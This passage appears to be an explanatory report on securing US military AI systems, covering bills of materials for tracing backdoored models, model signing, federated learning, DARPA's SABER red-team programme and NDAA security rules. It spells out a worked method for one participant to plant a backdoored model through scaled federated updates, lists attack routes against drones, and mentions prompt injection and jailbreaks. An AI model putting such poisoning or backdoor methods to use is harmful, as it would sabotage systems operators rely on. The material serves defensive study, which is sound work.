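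The search software has to enforce this rule. If it gives the model every document with directions to keep some of them secret, a clever question or a planted instruction may extract them. The owner must also protect saved conversations, since they contain the retrieved passages. Even with correct permissions, a model can still combine several harmless documents into an answer that reveals a secret.

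Retrieval can also be less useful than training. The model receives only the passages the search finds, so it may miss a pattern spread across thousands of reports. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls the general problem a Catch-22, because giving AI tools too much data creates security risks and giving them too little makes them less effective.

Access rules also depend on correct classification labels. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reported on 7 October that the DoD will try using AI to manage classification because it considers its current procedures outdated and dangerous to its mission. If the AI labels a document too low, retrieval could show it to people without the right clearance. A label that is too high may keep the document from analysts who need it.

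## What do agencies gain and risk by sharing data and models?

In November 2020, Nand Mulchandani, chief technology officer of the JAIC, then the DoD's artificial intelligence centre, said his staff were exploring how sharing data and models could produce a manifest that helps counter adversarial attacks. A manifest is a list of the datasets, base models, software and versions that make up an AI system. According to FedScoop, the JAIC was deploying 32 AI products, and Mulchandani considered the data used to train them its most valuable intellectual property. He did not say that a strategy against such attacks was on the way. The Department of Energy was also worried about these attacks and planned to work with companies to secure datasets and establish their provenance.

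Sharing gives agencies more varied training data, common tests and the chance to repair a fault once for everyone, but a single attack can then work against all of them. An agency can use a manifest to find which of its systems contain a bad model or dataset, though the manifest doesn't stop an attack. Nearly six years after Mulchandani's remarks, there are file formats, tools and official advice for making manifests, but no agreement on what every manifest must contain.

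### What goes into a manifest

Such a manifest is usually called an AI bill of materials. The idea comes from the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that its owner can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. An AI system also has weights and training data, which an ordinary software list leaves out.

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on a list of what to add. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) sets out 50 fields in seven groups, covering the manifest itself, the system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, the security measures and the performance figures. These fields matter most for tracing an attack:

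| Field | What it records | What an agency can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | A fingerprint of the weights file | Find exact copies of a model |
| Model description | Limits, dependencies and the earlier model that developers fine-tuned or distilled | Find a model's descendants |
| Dataset provenance | The data's sources, creator, collection, cleaning and labelling | Find models that learned from a bad source |
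| Dataset sensitivity | Whether the data is personal, copyrighted or related to national security | Decide who may receive the model |
| System components | The models, databases and software in a system | Get from a bad model to the systems that use it |

A model card gives some of the same information as a manifest, but in ordinary prose. It describes what a model is for, how well it did in tests and where it tends to fail. A data card does the same for a dataset. Cards help a buyer choose a model, but software can't search free text reliably, so the G7 agencies treat the card as a document that a manifest can link to.

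A manifest is reliable only if its supplier is honest, because an opponent who supplies a backdoored model can also supply a signed manifest for it. The agencies say that a manifest is not enough by itself and that owners need to connect it to tools that scan for known vulnerabilities. They considered adding a field for how much a system decides on its own, which would help in judging the damage a compromised agent could do, but left it out.

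### Finding every system built on a backdoored model

Suppose researchers announce that version 2 of a free image model contains a backdoor, and they publish the hash of its weights file. An agency runs 60 AI systems and keeps all their manifests in one database. Its engineers could proceed like this:

1. They search for the hash and find four systems with an exact copy of the model.
2. They search for models that name version 2 as their base. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so these models have different hashes. Seven more systems use one of them.
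3. They look for models built on those models, and repeat the search until it finds nothing new. This adds two systems.
4. They look for datasets that any of these models labelled or generated. One more system learned from such a dataset.
5. They list the systems whose manifests give the base model as unknown. There are six.

The agency now has 14 systems to deal with and six to investigate. Searching for the hash alone would have found only four. The agency can disconnect the most sensitive systems immediately and test the others with the trigger, if the researchers have published it. Further training may have disabled the backdoor in some descendants. The agency can then go back to an earlier approved model or retrain from a different base. For the six unknowns, engineers can ask the supplier or compare the weights with those of the bad model.

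The search can find a model only if people have recorded every link between it and the bad one. If they record each link 90% of the time, the agency can trace a model three steps away with a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%. Models at the end of long chains are therefore the easiest to miss, and they are also the least likely to have "version 2" in their names.

Rented models are even harder to identify. The G7 agencies tell manifest authors who have no access to the weights to write "unknown" in the hash field, and a provider could replace the model behind its service without the customer noticing. Even a perfect manifest cannot show which model produced a particular prediction, as the security company Trail of Bits pointed out to the US Army. An intelligence agency that had used a backdoored model for six months would want to recheck every report the model had influenced, and would need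 logs that record the model's hash next to each output to do so.

The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2026) requires federal agencies to inventory their AI uses every year, with limited exceptions. The inventory would help in working out which offices to call, but it lists uses rather than components and can be almost a year out of date when the news breaks.

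### The Army asks for manifests, then backs down

Three years after Mulchandani's remarks, the US Army tried to turn the idea into a requirement. On 30 October 2023 it asked companies how to produce AI bills of materials for Project Linchpin, which Breaking Defense described as the Army's first formal programme to build a trusted AI pipeline. The Army wanted a detailed list of everything needed to build, train, validate and configure a model, according to Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024). Software would extract the information automatically, as ExecutiveGov's *Army Issues RFI for Project Linchpin AI Bill of Materials* (2023) reported.

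Trail of Bits found several gaps in the plan besides the problem with predictions. The plan left out specialised hardware such as graphics processors, which can leak data, and models that a system uses through another company's service. The G7 list has since partly addressed both gaps by linking to a separate hardware list and including a field for connections to external services.

Companies had a different objection, fearing that a full account of how they had trained a model would give away their intellectual property. The Army had expected resistance. *Department of Defense is Tackling AI Challenges, Considering Bills of Materials* describes the difficulty of persuading companies. In April 2024 the Army gave in. Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, said the service would instead ask for a much shorter "summary card", which he compared to a baseball card with "certain stats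 about the algorithm", Breaking Defense reported.

Such a card would not help in the search above if it gave a model's accuracy and purpose but not its base. Bharat Patel, who led Project Linchpin, still wanted to know how the original model was trained and "who touched that model", according to C4ISRNET's *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (2024). As a possible compromise, a supplier could disclose the hashes of its base models and datasets without describing them, and the Army could compare these with the hashes of components known to be bad. Private datasets and methods would stay private, but the Army could still recognise any public model by its hash, which some suppliers might dislike.

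The US Army's *Software Bill of Materials Policy* (2024) requires programme offices to store lists of their software components securely and monitor them across all their programmes for vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks. These lists can reveal a compromised code library in an AI system, but not poisoned training data.

To protect the models themselves, the Army is relying more on controlling where the work happens. Bang argued that it is easier to keep out poisoned data and backdoors when developers work in a DoD-owned environment. European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's New Project Linchpin* (2025) describes a pipeline that collects and validates sensor data, trains models in a secure environment, sends them to the field and monitors their performance. A common pipeline should make it much easier to keep good records, but it is also an attractive target because an intruder who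 changes it may be able to change every model it produces.

### Signed models

Agencies can sign a model the same way as a dataset. One signature covers the hashes of all the model's files, including the weights and settings, and software checks the signature before a drone or server loads the model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a free tool for this in April 2025.

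Signing protects against what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, where an attacker trains a poisoned version separately and puts it in place of the real one. They recommend checking the hash periodically while the model is in service, and requiring several people to approve each new version. Training is harder to protect because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Checking the result by repeating the training run is also difficult, because the same data and settings don't usually produce exactly the same weights.

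If a developer unknowingly signs a backdoored model, the signature will still be valid after someone discovers the backdoor. The agency then has to withdraw its approval of that version, and a drone that has been offline for a month won't have received notice of the withdrawal.

Loading a model can be dangerous even if its weights are sound. Some common file formats can hold program code as well as weights, and the code runs when someone opens the file. In NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, cybersecurity agencies from eight countries, including New Zealand, Australia, Britain and the United States, warn that people keep uploading such files to popular model-sharing sites without setting off the sites' security checks. They recommend formats that can hold only weights. Switching to these formats rarely has significant drawbacks and is probably the easiest measure in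 the guidance to adopt.

The agencies also want organisations to require AI bills of materials from suppliers, check hashes and signatures, and keep a registry of the exact model versions they have tested and approved. ASD's ACSC (2025), the Australian centre among the eight, first published the guidance in October 2025. The NSA released it in March 2026, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*.

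### What is in use and what is only proposed

*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) describes the practical use of AI bills of materials as still at an early stage. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main file formats for software bills of materials, can now also record models and datasets. Security companies sell tools that produce AI bills of materials, and more than one major contractor claims to make them internally, possibly in anticipation of government requirements.

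Friedman and Leiserson's main complaint is that nobody has agreed on a minimum set of fields for a manifest. They argue that the G7 list can't serve as one because it is explicitly not mandatory, and because fields such as "security controls" are so open-ended that two companies could fill them in quite differently. Even names and version numbers have caused trouble in ordinary software lists. If a government required manifests now, some suppliers might collect data of little use while others did too little. Friedman and Leiserson would rather start with a short list that most developers could manage.

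There is now a firmer baseline for ordinary software, in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which agencies from several countries issued in July. It applies to AI software too, though ASD's ACSC (2026) notes that AI may need additional elements. The position in the autumn of 2026 is roughly this:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Army software bills of materials | Army policy since August 2024 |
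| Army requirement for AI bills of materials | Dropped in April 2024 |
| Army summary card | Announced in April 2024 as the replacement |
| File formats and commercial tools for AI bills of materials | Available, with uneven use |
| G7 list of fields | Voluntary |
| Signed models and registries of approved versions | Tools available, official advice voluntary |
| A DoD-wide standard for AI bills of materials | Proposed |

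### Rules and obstacles

OMB's 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires civilian agencies to share custom-developed AI code, including models and their weights, across the federal government when the AI is in active use. This applies whether the agency wrote the code or bought it. Where practicable, agencies must also publish the code as open source. The rule seems fairly stable, since Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the Biden administration's earlier memorandum had similar instructions.

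The exceptions cover most of what an opponent would want to attack. An agency can withhold code if the law restricts sharing (as with classified information and export-controlled technology), if a contract forbids it, or if sharing would create an identifiable risk to national security, privacy or the agency's own operations. The memorandum also doesn't apply to AI in national security systems. These exceptions make sense for security, because publishing a model's weights gives every attacker white-box access. OMB also warns agencies that a model may reveal sensitive details of its training data.

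In May 2021, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered DoD organisations to share data as widely as possible and list it in a common catalogue. The Army has since published standards for what it calls a data mesh, a set of separate databases that follow common rules. Breaking Defense reported that the standards would become mandatory for all Army programmes. A mesh is easier to secure than one large store, since an intruder in one database doesn't automatically reach the others. The US Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* describes a "model armory" under development, from which soldiers could request AI tools that work without a network connection.

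Classification limits this sharing. Under the cautious rule that users need clearance for all the data used to train a model, one secret dataset can prevent an agency from sharing an otherwise harmless model. Allies face the same problem with material that a country reserves for its own citizens. They can avoid this problem on a particular project by collecting data together from the start. In a trial in England in April 2023, Australian, British and American forces exchanged models and retrained them while drones were in the air, according to the British defence ministry.

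Contractors' rights can also prevent sharing. An agency that bought only permission to use a model can't give it to another agency. OMB advises agencies to keep sufficient rights to government data and to any improvements, such as cleaning and labelling, and to avoid depending on one vendor. According to JD Supra's reading of the memorandum, OMB expects agencies to retain the ability to reuse and share code and models where the law allows. The National Law Review advises contractors to consider how the sharing rule could affect their proprietary information. Contractors may respond by charging more, or by offering a standard commercial model that the rule on custom code doesn't cover.

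### Federated learning

With federated learning, several agencies train one model together and keep their data at home:

1. A coordinator sends the current weights to every agency.
2. Each agency trains the model briefly on its own data.
3. Each agency sends back an update, which is the change in every weight.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, adds the average to the weights and begins another round.

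If n agencies have equal amounts of data, w is the current set of weights and uᵢ is agency i's update, the new weights are

w + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n.

A dishonest participant can use this formula to replace the model with a backdoored version it has trained, whose weights are w*. It sends the update n(w* − w), which averaging reduces to w* − w. If training is almost finished, the honest agencies' updates are small and hardly interfere.

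For example, five agencies are training a model together, and one of its weights is 2. Four honest agencies send updates of +0.01. An attacker who controls the fifth agency's update wants the weight to be 3, so he sends +5. The average update is 5.04/5, or about 1.01, which makes the new weight about 3.01. The attacker needed only one round and never touched the other agencies' data. No agency has to be disloyal, since an intruder on the fifth agency's network or a contractor who runs its training could send the update.

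The coordinator can limit the size of each update. With a limit of 0.1, the attacker can move the average by at most 0.02 per round, so the same change takes about 50 rounds. The attacker may still succeed by continuing for that long, because the honest agencies' clean data does little to undo a backdoor.

Another option is to take the median of the updates for each weight instead of the average. In the example the median is 0.01, and the attacker's +5 has no effect. An attacker would need to control three of the five agencies to choose the median freely. However, this defence also suppresses updates from honest agencies whose data is unusual. If only the navy has pictures of ships, it may be the only agency to send a large update for the weights used to recognise them. Taking the median will then remove the effect of the navy's update, although its unusual pictures were a good reason to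 include the navy.

Federated learning can also leak secrets. Researchers have reconstructed training images from the updates of image models, so security officials would probably have to treat an update computed from secret pictures as secret too. Cryptographic methods can hide each update and show the coordinator only the total, but then the coordinator can't inspect individual updates for signs of poisoning. Agencies that worry more about their partners leaking secrets than sabotaging the model might accept that, but it is a poor choice if the main worry is an intruder who could submit poisoned updates.

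### One model or five?

Suppose five agencies each run a vehicle detector, and a certain attack fools each detector 30% of the time. If the detectors fail independently, the attack fools all five with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If the agencies share one detector, the figure is 30%. That looks like a decisive argument against sharing, but the other outcomes matter too:

| The attack fools | Five independent models | One shared model |
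|---|---|---|
| All five agencies | 0.24% | 30% |
| At least three | 16% | 30% |
| At least one | 83% | 30% |

The attack fools an average of 1.5 of the five agencies whether or not they share a model. Sharing a model gives an opponent who wants to move a convoy past all five a far better chance, but it lowers the chances of a fraudster who needs just one agency to accept a fake document.

Real models trained on similar data rarely fail independently. Suppose 20% of attempts exploit a weakness common to all five models, and the remaining attempts fool each model independently 12.5% of the time. Each model still fails 30% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), but the attack fools all five about 20% of the time, some 80 times as often as with independent models. Five agencies that buy detectors from five companies may think their detectors fail independently when all five companies started from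 the same free base model. The agencies could check for a shared base model by comparing manifests.

Sharing can also lower the failure rate. One agency may have mostly desert pictures and another mostly snow, and a model trained on both should perform better on each. Agencies can also share tests, which gives small agencies access to attacks they couldn't afford to develop. If these measures cut the shared model's failure rate from 30% to 20%, the attack would fool an average of one agency in five instead of 1.5, but it would still fool all five at once 20% of the time.

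The risk of theft grows with the number of agencies. If five agencies each have a 5% chance of losing a copy of their model each year, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. Losing a shared model exposes all five agencies, rather than only the one that lost it. A shared model is quicker to repair, because engineers can fix it once and send the new version to everyone instead of waiting for each agency to fix its own. A bad or malicious update would spread just as fast, so it is safer to send each new version to one agency and wait before sending it to the rest. Agencies can share incident reports whether or not they share models.

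Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the government buy AI systems from several developers, so that staff can use one company's model to check another's work. The eight-nation guidance similarly recommends running different models on the same problem and investigating when they disagree, though it acknowledges that this may cost too much for low-risk uses. For tasks where simultaneous failure would be very dangerous, such as warning of an attack, agencies could share tests and manifests but keep at least two models with different bases. At least one should be trained on data that the others have never used.

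## How are military AI systems tested against attack?

Testers can score a model on attacked images without a field test. A military system also has sensors, radio links, databases and an operator, and an opponent has to get an attack past whichever of these stand in the way. The DoD already has free software for scoring models, but it is relying largely on DARPA's SABER programme to learn how to attack whole systems in the field. SABER began awarding contracts in February 2026 and had no public results by early October.

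### From the model to the mission

Suppose a detector misses 80% of the vehicles in a set of altered images when testers feed the images straight to the model. In the field, the red team first has to learn enough about the detector to design the alteration, and might succeed half the time. Then it has to get the alteration in front of the camera at a suitable angle and in usable light, which might work 60% of the time. If the detector does miss the vehicle, a second sensor or the operator may still notice it half the time. The complete attack then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 12%.

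But a system can also be weaker than its model's score suggests, because the red team can choose another route. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on these risks has been "overly focused on the model". In slides for companies interested in the programme, DARPA marks eight ways to attack a drone and the software that supports it:

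| Target | What a red team could do |
|---|---|
| Surroundings, while the army collects training data | Stage scenes that poison the data |
| Sensors | Manipulate them directly |
| Link from the sensors to the data store | Corrupt the feed |
| Database | Break in and poison the data |
| Model in development | Alter the model itself |
| Live feed to the fielded model | Degrade it |
| Fielded model | Probe it to copy information or recreate training data |
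| Surroundings, during a mission | Add a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch |

Civilian testing has a similar gap. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that most AI red teams look for flaws in individual models and overlook how models, users and their surroundings interact. They propose testing both the model and the whole system, from design to use, with teams whose expertise extends beyond the technology. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, treats AI red teaming as a specialised form of cyber red teaming. That fits the table above, where half the rows involve breaking into something or interfering with a data link.

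Red teams need common names for attack techniques so that they can compare their work. They usually take these names from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that grew out of a list published by Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE in 2020. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as gaining access to a model or preparing an attack. A team that used a patch to hide a truck could record that it trained a substitute model, crafted adversarial data, used its access to the physical environment and evaded the detector. Another team could then see which techniques nobody had tried. Ticking off techniques is a poor measure of security, though, because the catalogue contains only known attacks and a tick doesn't show how thoroughly a team tested a technique.

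### How SABER works

SABER combines physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare attacks. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said that nobody had fully explored how an opponent could combine attacks to cause real harm. The programme's solicitation gives some examples. Glare-resistant printing could make an adversarial patch work better in sunlight. An attacker who broke into the training data store could poison the data so that a vehicle drove well on the test range but badly in one particular environment. A transmitter could subtly disturb sensors across several parts of the spectrum.

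SABER's red team may hack into the vehicle's systems, but it must then attack the AI. It may read or change the model's weights, but it may not take direct control of the steering. This rule keeps the experiments focused on weaknesses that ordinary cyber tests would miss. It also means that SABER will not measure everything an opponent could do to the vehicle, since a real opponent would be willing to take direct control of the steering.

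The owners of existing autonomous systems bring them to the exercises and help run them. Contractors develop the attacks, and one of them combines everyone's work into a single toolkit. A government team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. The DoD has used a comparable process for ordinary cybersecurity for years, in which testers first look for weaknesses together with a system's developers and later attack it as an enemy would. According to DARPA's slides, AI testing has not moved beyond looking for isolated weaknesses, and the DoD lacks suitable tools, test sites and procedures, as well as guidelines for certifying AI red teams.

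According to the solicitation, the red team gets no passwords, weights or pre-installed backdoors in advance. However, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the team will receive general information about each system, and that DARPA plans to compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access (the last presumably means the attackers can't even query the model). This comparison could be one of the programme's most useful parts. If an adversarial patch works only when the red team has the weights, armed forces have a good reason to pay for anti-tamper equipment, but if it works nearly as well without them, hiding the weights gives little protection against that attack.

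DARPA also plans to vary how stealthy the attacks are. It will test poisoned data, but contractors, like a real opponent, will have no guarantee that the system's owners will retrain on the planted data.

### Two exercises

The programme lasts 24 months. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months attacking ground vehicles and another nine attacking drones. The last two months are for writing up the methods. Each nine-month exercise includes four experiments of about a week each, in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, to establish a baseline. The later experiments add the contractors' new techniques.

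In the first exercise, a ground vehicle has to drive itself across country to a set point. It will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, lidar, radar and satellite positioning. The red team tries to lower the vehicle's average speed by corrupting what it perceives. Average speed is a better measure than the number of mislabelled objects, because a vehicle can mislabel a bush as a rock and drive round it without losing time.

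DARPA hasn't named the vehicle. One question in the FAQ is worded as if it comes from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, and the answer doesn't correct this. DARPA ran RACER's final experiment at Fort Irwin in California, so the technology is at least mature enough to test against attack.

The second exercise uses small helicopter-type drones on reconnaissance or strike missions, and the red team tries to make more of the missions fail. The drones will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras, so there are fewer sensors to fool. But it is much harder to decide where to put a patch, because a drone can approach from any direction, while a ground vehicle follows a fairly predictable path. DARPA chose two such different systems hoping that methods that work on both will also work on new ones.

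SABER covers only small models that interpret sensor data, not language models. DARPA told contractors to assume that the machines operate independently instead of in swarms. DARPA also says in the FAQ that it will consider a human supervisor's decisions when it judges an attack, so fooling the model may not be enough if the supervisor steps in.

### Scoring the red team

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with the formula

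R = 1/(θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights θ add up to 1 and reflect each factor's importance in that exercise. A quick, cheap and damaging attack therefore has a high R. DARPA wants R to exceed the baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

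The solicitation gives no values for the weights, so this example assumes 0.6 for performance and 0.2 each for time and cost. In the baseline experiment, the red team cuts the vehicle's speed to 80% of normal, and T and C are both 0.5. R is then 1/(0.48 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 1.47. To meet the target of a 40% increase in R with the same preparation time and cost, the team would have to cut the vehicle's speed to about 48% of normal.

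The team could also reach the 20% target without slowing the vehicle any further, by reducing T and C from 0.5 to about 0.22. This would be real progress, since an opponent can use an attack on more vehicles if it requires fewer resources. But the improvement in R alone would not show whether the attack had become more damaging or just required fewer resources.

With these weights, a team can even outscore the baseline attack by doing nothing. It spends no time or money and leaves P at 1, so its score is 1/0.6, or 1.67. After the baseline experiments, DARPA plans to decide how to scale time and cost, and it could choose values that avoid this problem. Reporting P, T and C separately would still be much more informative. A commander deciding whether to send the vehicle out needs to know how much an attack slowed it, and gets little help from knowing how much the red team improved over nine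 months.

### Contracts, but no public results

BAE Systems received the first known contract, worth $3,888,370, on 1 February 2026. DARPA agreed to reimburse the company's costs instead of fixing a price because it considered the research too uncertain to estimate in advance. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), which added that more contracts might follow. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

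If the 24 months began with BAE's contract, the first two experiments on ground vehicles were due in June and August 2026, and the drone exercise was due to begin in March 2027. If DARPA waited for Kitware, these dates would be about three months later. Either way, the programme was probably still in its first exercise in October 2026, so the lack of results is not a sign of failure.

The public may not learn much even when SABER ends. Everyone at the exercises needs a Secret clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. DARPA has good reason for these restrictions, because a list of working attacks on American vehicles would be useful to an opponent, but they also prevent outside researchers from checking how effective the attacks were.

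SABER's red team will report its findings to the systems' owners, but improving the systems is outside SABER's scope, so someone else will have to pay for the repairs.

### Free tools for scoring models

Most programmes will never have a red team like SABER's, so they need a cheaper way to test their models. The CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) develops testing software that any DoD programme can use. In *CDAO JATIC*, Kitware, which makes some of the tools, describes DoD testing as fragmented, with separate programmes building tools that may not work together. The CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) set out the aim of developing compatible tools that would support many kinds of model.

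Slides in the CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) list the main tools. A team testing a drone's detector could use them roughly like this:

1. Compare the test images with the training images, using a library from the company ARiA that measures how similar and complex datasets are.
2. Run the detector on the clean test images.
3. Use Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit to alter the images in ways that a real sensor might, and run the detector again.
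4. Attack the images with IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and GARD's Armory testbed.
5. Use Kitware's XAI Toolkit to make heat maps of the parts of each image that influenced the answer.

The third step is easy to skip, but it allows testers to compare the attack's effect with that of ordinary changes in the images. If ordinary changes cut the detection rate from 90% to 60% and the attack cuts it to 55%, the programme should probably work on the ordinary changes first. The heat maps may help explain a failure, for instance by showing that the detector was responding to a patch in the corner of the image.

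IBM also worked with the CDAO on HEART, a version of its toolbox for DoD uses such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. HEART, the original toolbox and Armory are all open source, so opponents can download them too. This makes the tests a useful minimum standard, because if a free, ready-made attack defeats a model, almost anyone who can deliver that attack can easily defeat it too.

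None of this software can show whether an opponent could get that far. In slides from 2022, the CDAO also warned that software keeps changing after fielding and that opponents will adapt to a system's weaknesses, so an old score may no longer apply. In its current testing guidance, the CDAO asks programmes whether they have tested both the components and the integrated system, and whether they can monitor it continuously.

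### Crowds against chatbots

The CDAO has tested language models differently, by asking large numbers of people to look for faults. In a pilot whose results the DoD announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three popular models for use in military medicine, on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. The participants reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

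That total is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Eight hundred faults would be alarming in 2,000 conversations but might be tolerable for some uses in 200,000. The total also combines security weaknesses with bias, which can occur without an attacker. Clinicians are well suited to noticing a wrong dose in a summary, but they don't test a system the way a hostile intelligence service would attack it. In an earlier pilot, in 2024, the CDAO offered members of the public cash for finding bias in a chatbot.

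As far as the public accounts show, neither pilot involved agents or planted instructions. Since SABER excludes language models, the DoD has published little about how well its own agents would withstand a serious attack. The best public evidence still comes from tests of commercial models.

### The operational test office

A programme that wants to field its system has little incentive to hire the best attackers. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 partly because of such conflicts of interest. The armed services run their own operational tests, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes and reports on the results to the defence secretary and Congress. Bastian named the office as a SABER partner, along with US Cyber Command and the NSA.

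In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated other work and said the change would save more than $300 million a year.

The services can still attack their own AI systems to test them without the office. But fewer people outside the services will now be available to check whether a red team had enough time or tried any attacks the developers hadn't prepared for. Judging a red team's work on an AI system also takes skills that few testers have. If SABER produces a good method, the DoD will need people with the expertise and authority to make reluctant programmes use it.

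Allies have published less about this kind of testing. The most relevant public example is TORVICE, a trial that Australia, Britain and the United States held in South Australia in late 2023. American and British robotic vehicles carried out practice missions while testers used electronic warfare and lasers against them and interfered with their positioning signals. The partners said the trial identified vulnerabilities, but they did not publish figures. The trial tested whole systems, but the attacks mainly targeted sensors and signals rather than the way the models had learned.

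### What a test can establish

When a red team fails, testers learn that this team could not defeat this system with the time, money and access it had. If an attack fails in ten independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and after 30 failures the limit is about 10%. These limits apply only to that attack under those conditions. A different team might succeed on its first try with a better adversarial patch, just as later attacks have repeatedly defeated published defences against evasion.

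A failed attack is more reassuring if the attackers had every advantage. If skilled attackers with the model's weights, plenty of time and a description of the defence still can't slow the vehicle, an opponent with less will probably struggle too. But if the attackers spend the whole week trying to get onto the network and never reach the model, the test gives no evidence of how well the model resists attack. DARPA's plan to test several levels of access should help testers assess the network and the model separately.

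A failure during a test attack proves that a weakness exists only if the attack caused the failure. Autonomous vehicles slow down for many reasons, such as rain or a steep slope. Suppose a vehicle averages 20 kilometres per hour and its speed typically varies by 4 from run to run. With five attacked runs and five normal ones, the averages have to differ by nearly 6 kilometres per hour before testers can be reasonably confident that the attack had an effect. With 20 runs of each, a difference of about 2.6 is enough. Testers who have only a week could easily miss an attack that slows the vehicle by a tenth, or 2 kilometres per hour. They should also alternate attacked and normal runs so that they don't mistake the effect of a change in the weather for that of the attack.

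Even a clear success in a test is weak evidence of how likely the attack is in war. That depends on whether an opponent knows about the weakness, can reach the system and has no easier option, such as jamming the vehicle's radio. Including time and cost in SABER's score helps in judging this, because an attack that needs a day and a roll of printed vinyl is more worrying than one that needs a laboratory. But the red team's costs are those of American contractors, and an opponent's may be quite different.

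A test result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Retraining the model afterward may stop an old attack from working but introduce a new weakness. Testers can automatically repeat known attacks after every update with little effort. Automating the search for new attacks is harder, although DARPA hopes an AI agent will eventually recommend which attacks to try against a given system.

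## What do law and official guidance require?

US law requires the DoD to write security rules for its AI systems, but it doesn't say how well a model has to withstand an attack. Congress ordered these rules in December 2025, along with security requirements for contractors. Defence contractors already have to report many network intrusions but have no general duty to report attacks on AI. Proposals to create one were still before Congress in early December 2026. British and NATO documents call for testing but mostly leave programmes to decide which attacks to try.

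### A security policy for the DoD

Congress sets US defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the defence secretary to develop and implement a department-wide cybersecurity policy for machine learning within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must cover a system's entire life, staff training, the use of industry frameworks, and standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

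It also has to address seven named threats: model serialization attacks (code hidden in model files), model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and supply chain attacks.

The list omits evasion. The word "including" before the list leaves room for other threats, but an official could write a compliant policy that covers only the seven listed and never mentions evasion attacks such as a patch on a truck's roof. The list suits language models and office networks better than a drone's detector. It also doesn't name data poisoning, though poisoning could count as a supply chain attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) puts data poisoning and counterfeit parts under section 1512, but the act names them in section 1513.

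Congress also told the secretary to review how well the DoD's existing practices work and to report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in the DoD's defences, assess the risk from AI software that staff use with or without permission, and say whether the DoD needs more money or legal powers. It could be the most useful document produced under section 1512, because nobody outside the department knows in full which defences its programmes use.

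Section 1512 doesn't require the DoD to publish either the policy or the report. It is unclear whether the DoD met the two deadlines, and outsiders might not notice if it had missed them.

### How section 1513 reaches contractors

Section 1512 tells the DoD how to run its own systems, but companies build most of them. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), Congress ordered a second document, a security framework that contractors will eventually have to follow. It must deal with insider threats, poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of models and data. The requirements would reach a company in roughly these steps:

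1. The DoD writes the framework, using NIST's existing cybersecurity publications where it can.
2. It amends the DFARS, the DoD's supplement to the federal purchasing rules, or takes similar action.
3. Contracting officers put the new requirements into contracts.
4. The contractor adopts the required practices, and assessors check them through an extended version of an existing scheme such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

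CMMC checks whether defence contractors protect certain sensitive data on their networks. Its middle level is based on 110 safeguards from a NIST list, such as limiting access and keeping logs. Extending it to AI would be a sensible way to protect weights and training data, because the same safeguards work for any valuable file. But a company could pass every check and still deliver a detector that a printed pattern can fool. The DoD would have to add tests of the model itself to catch that flaw.

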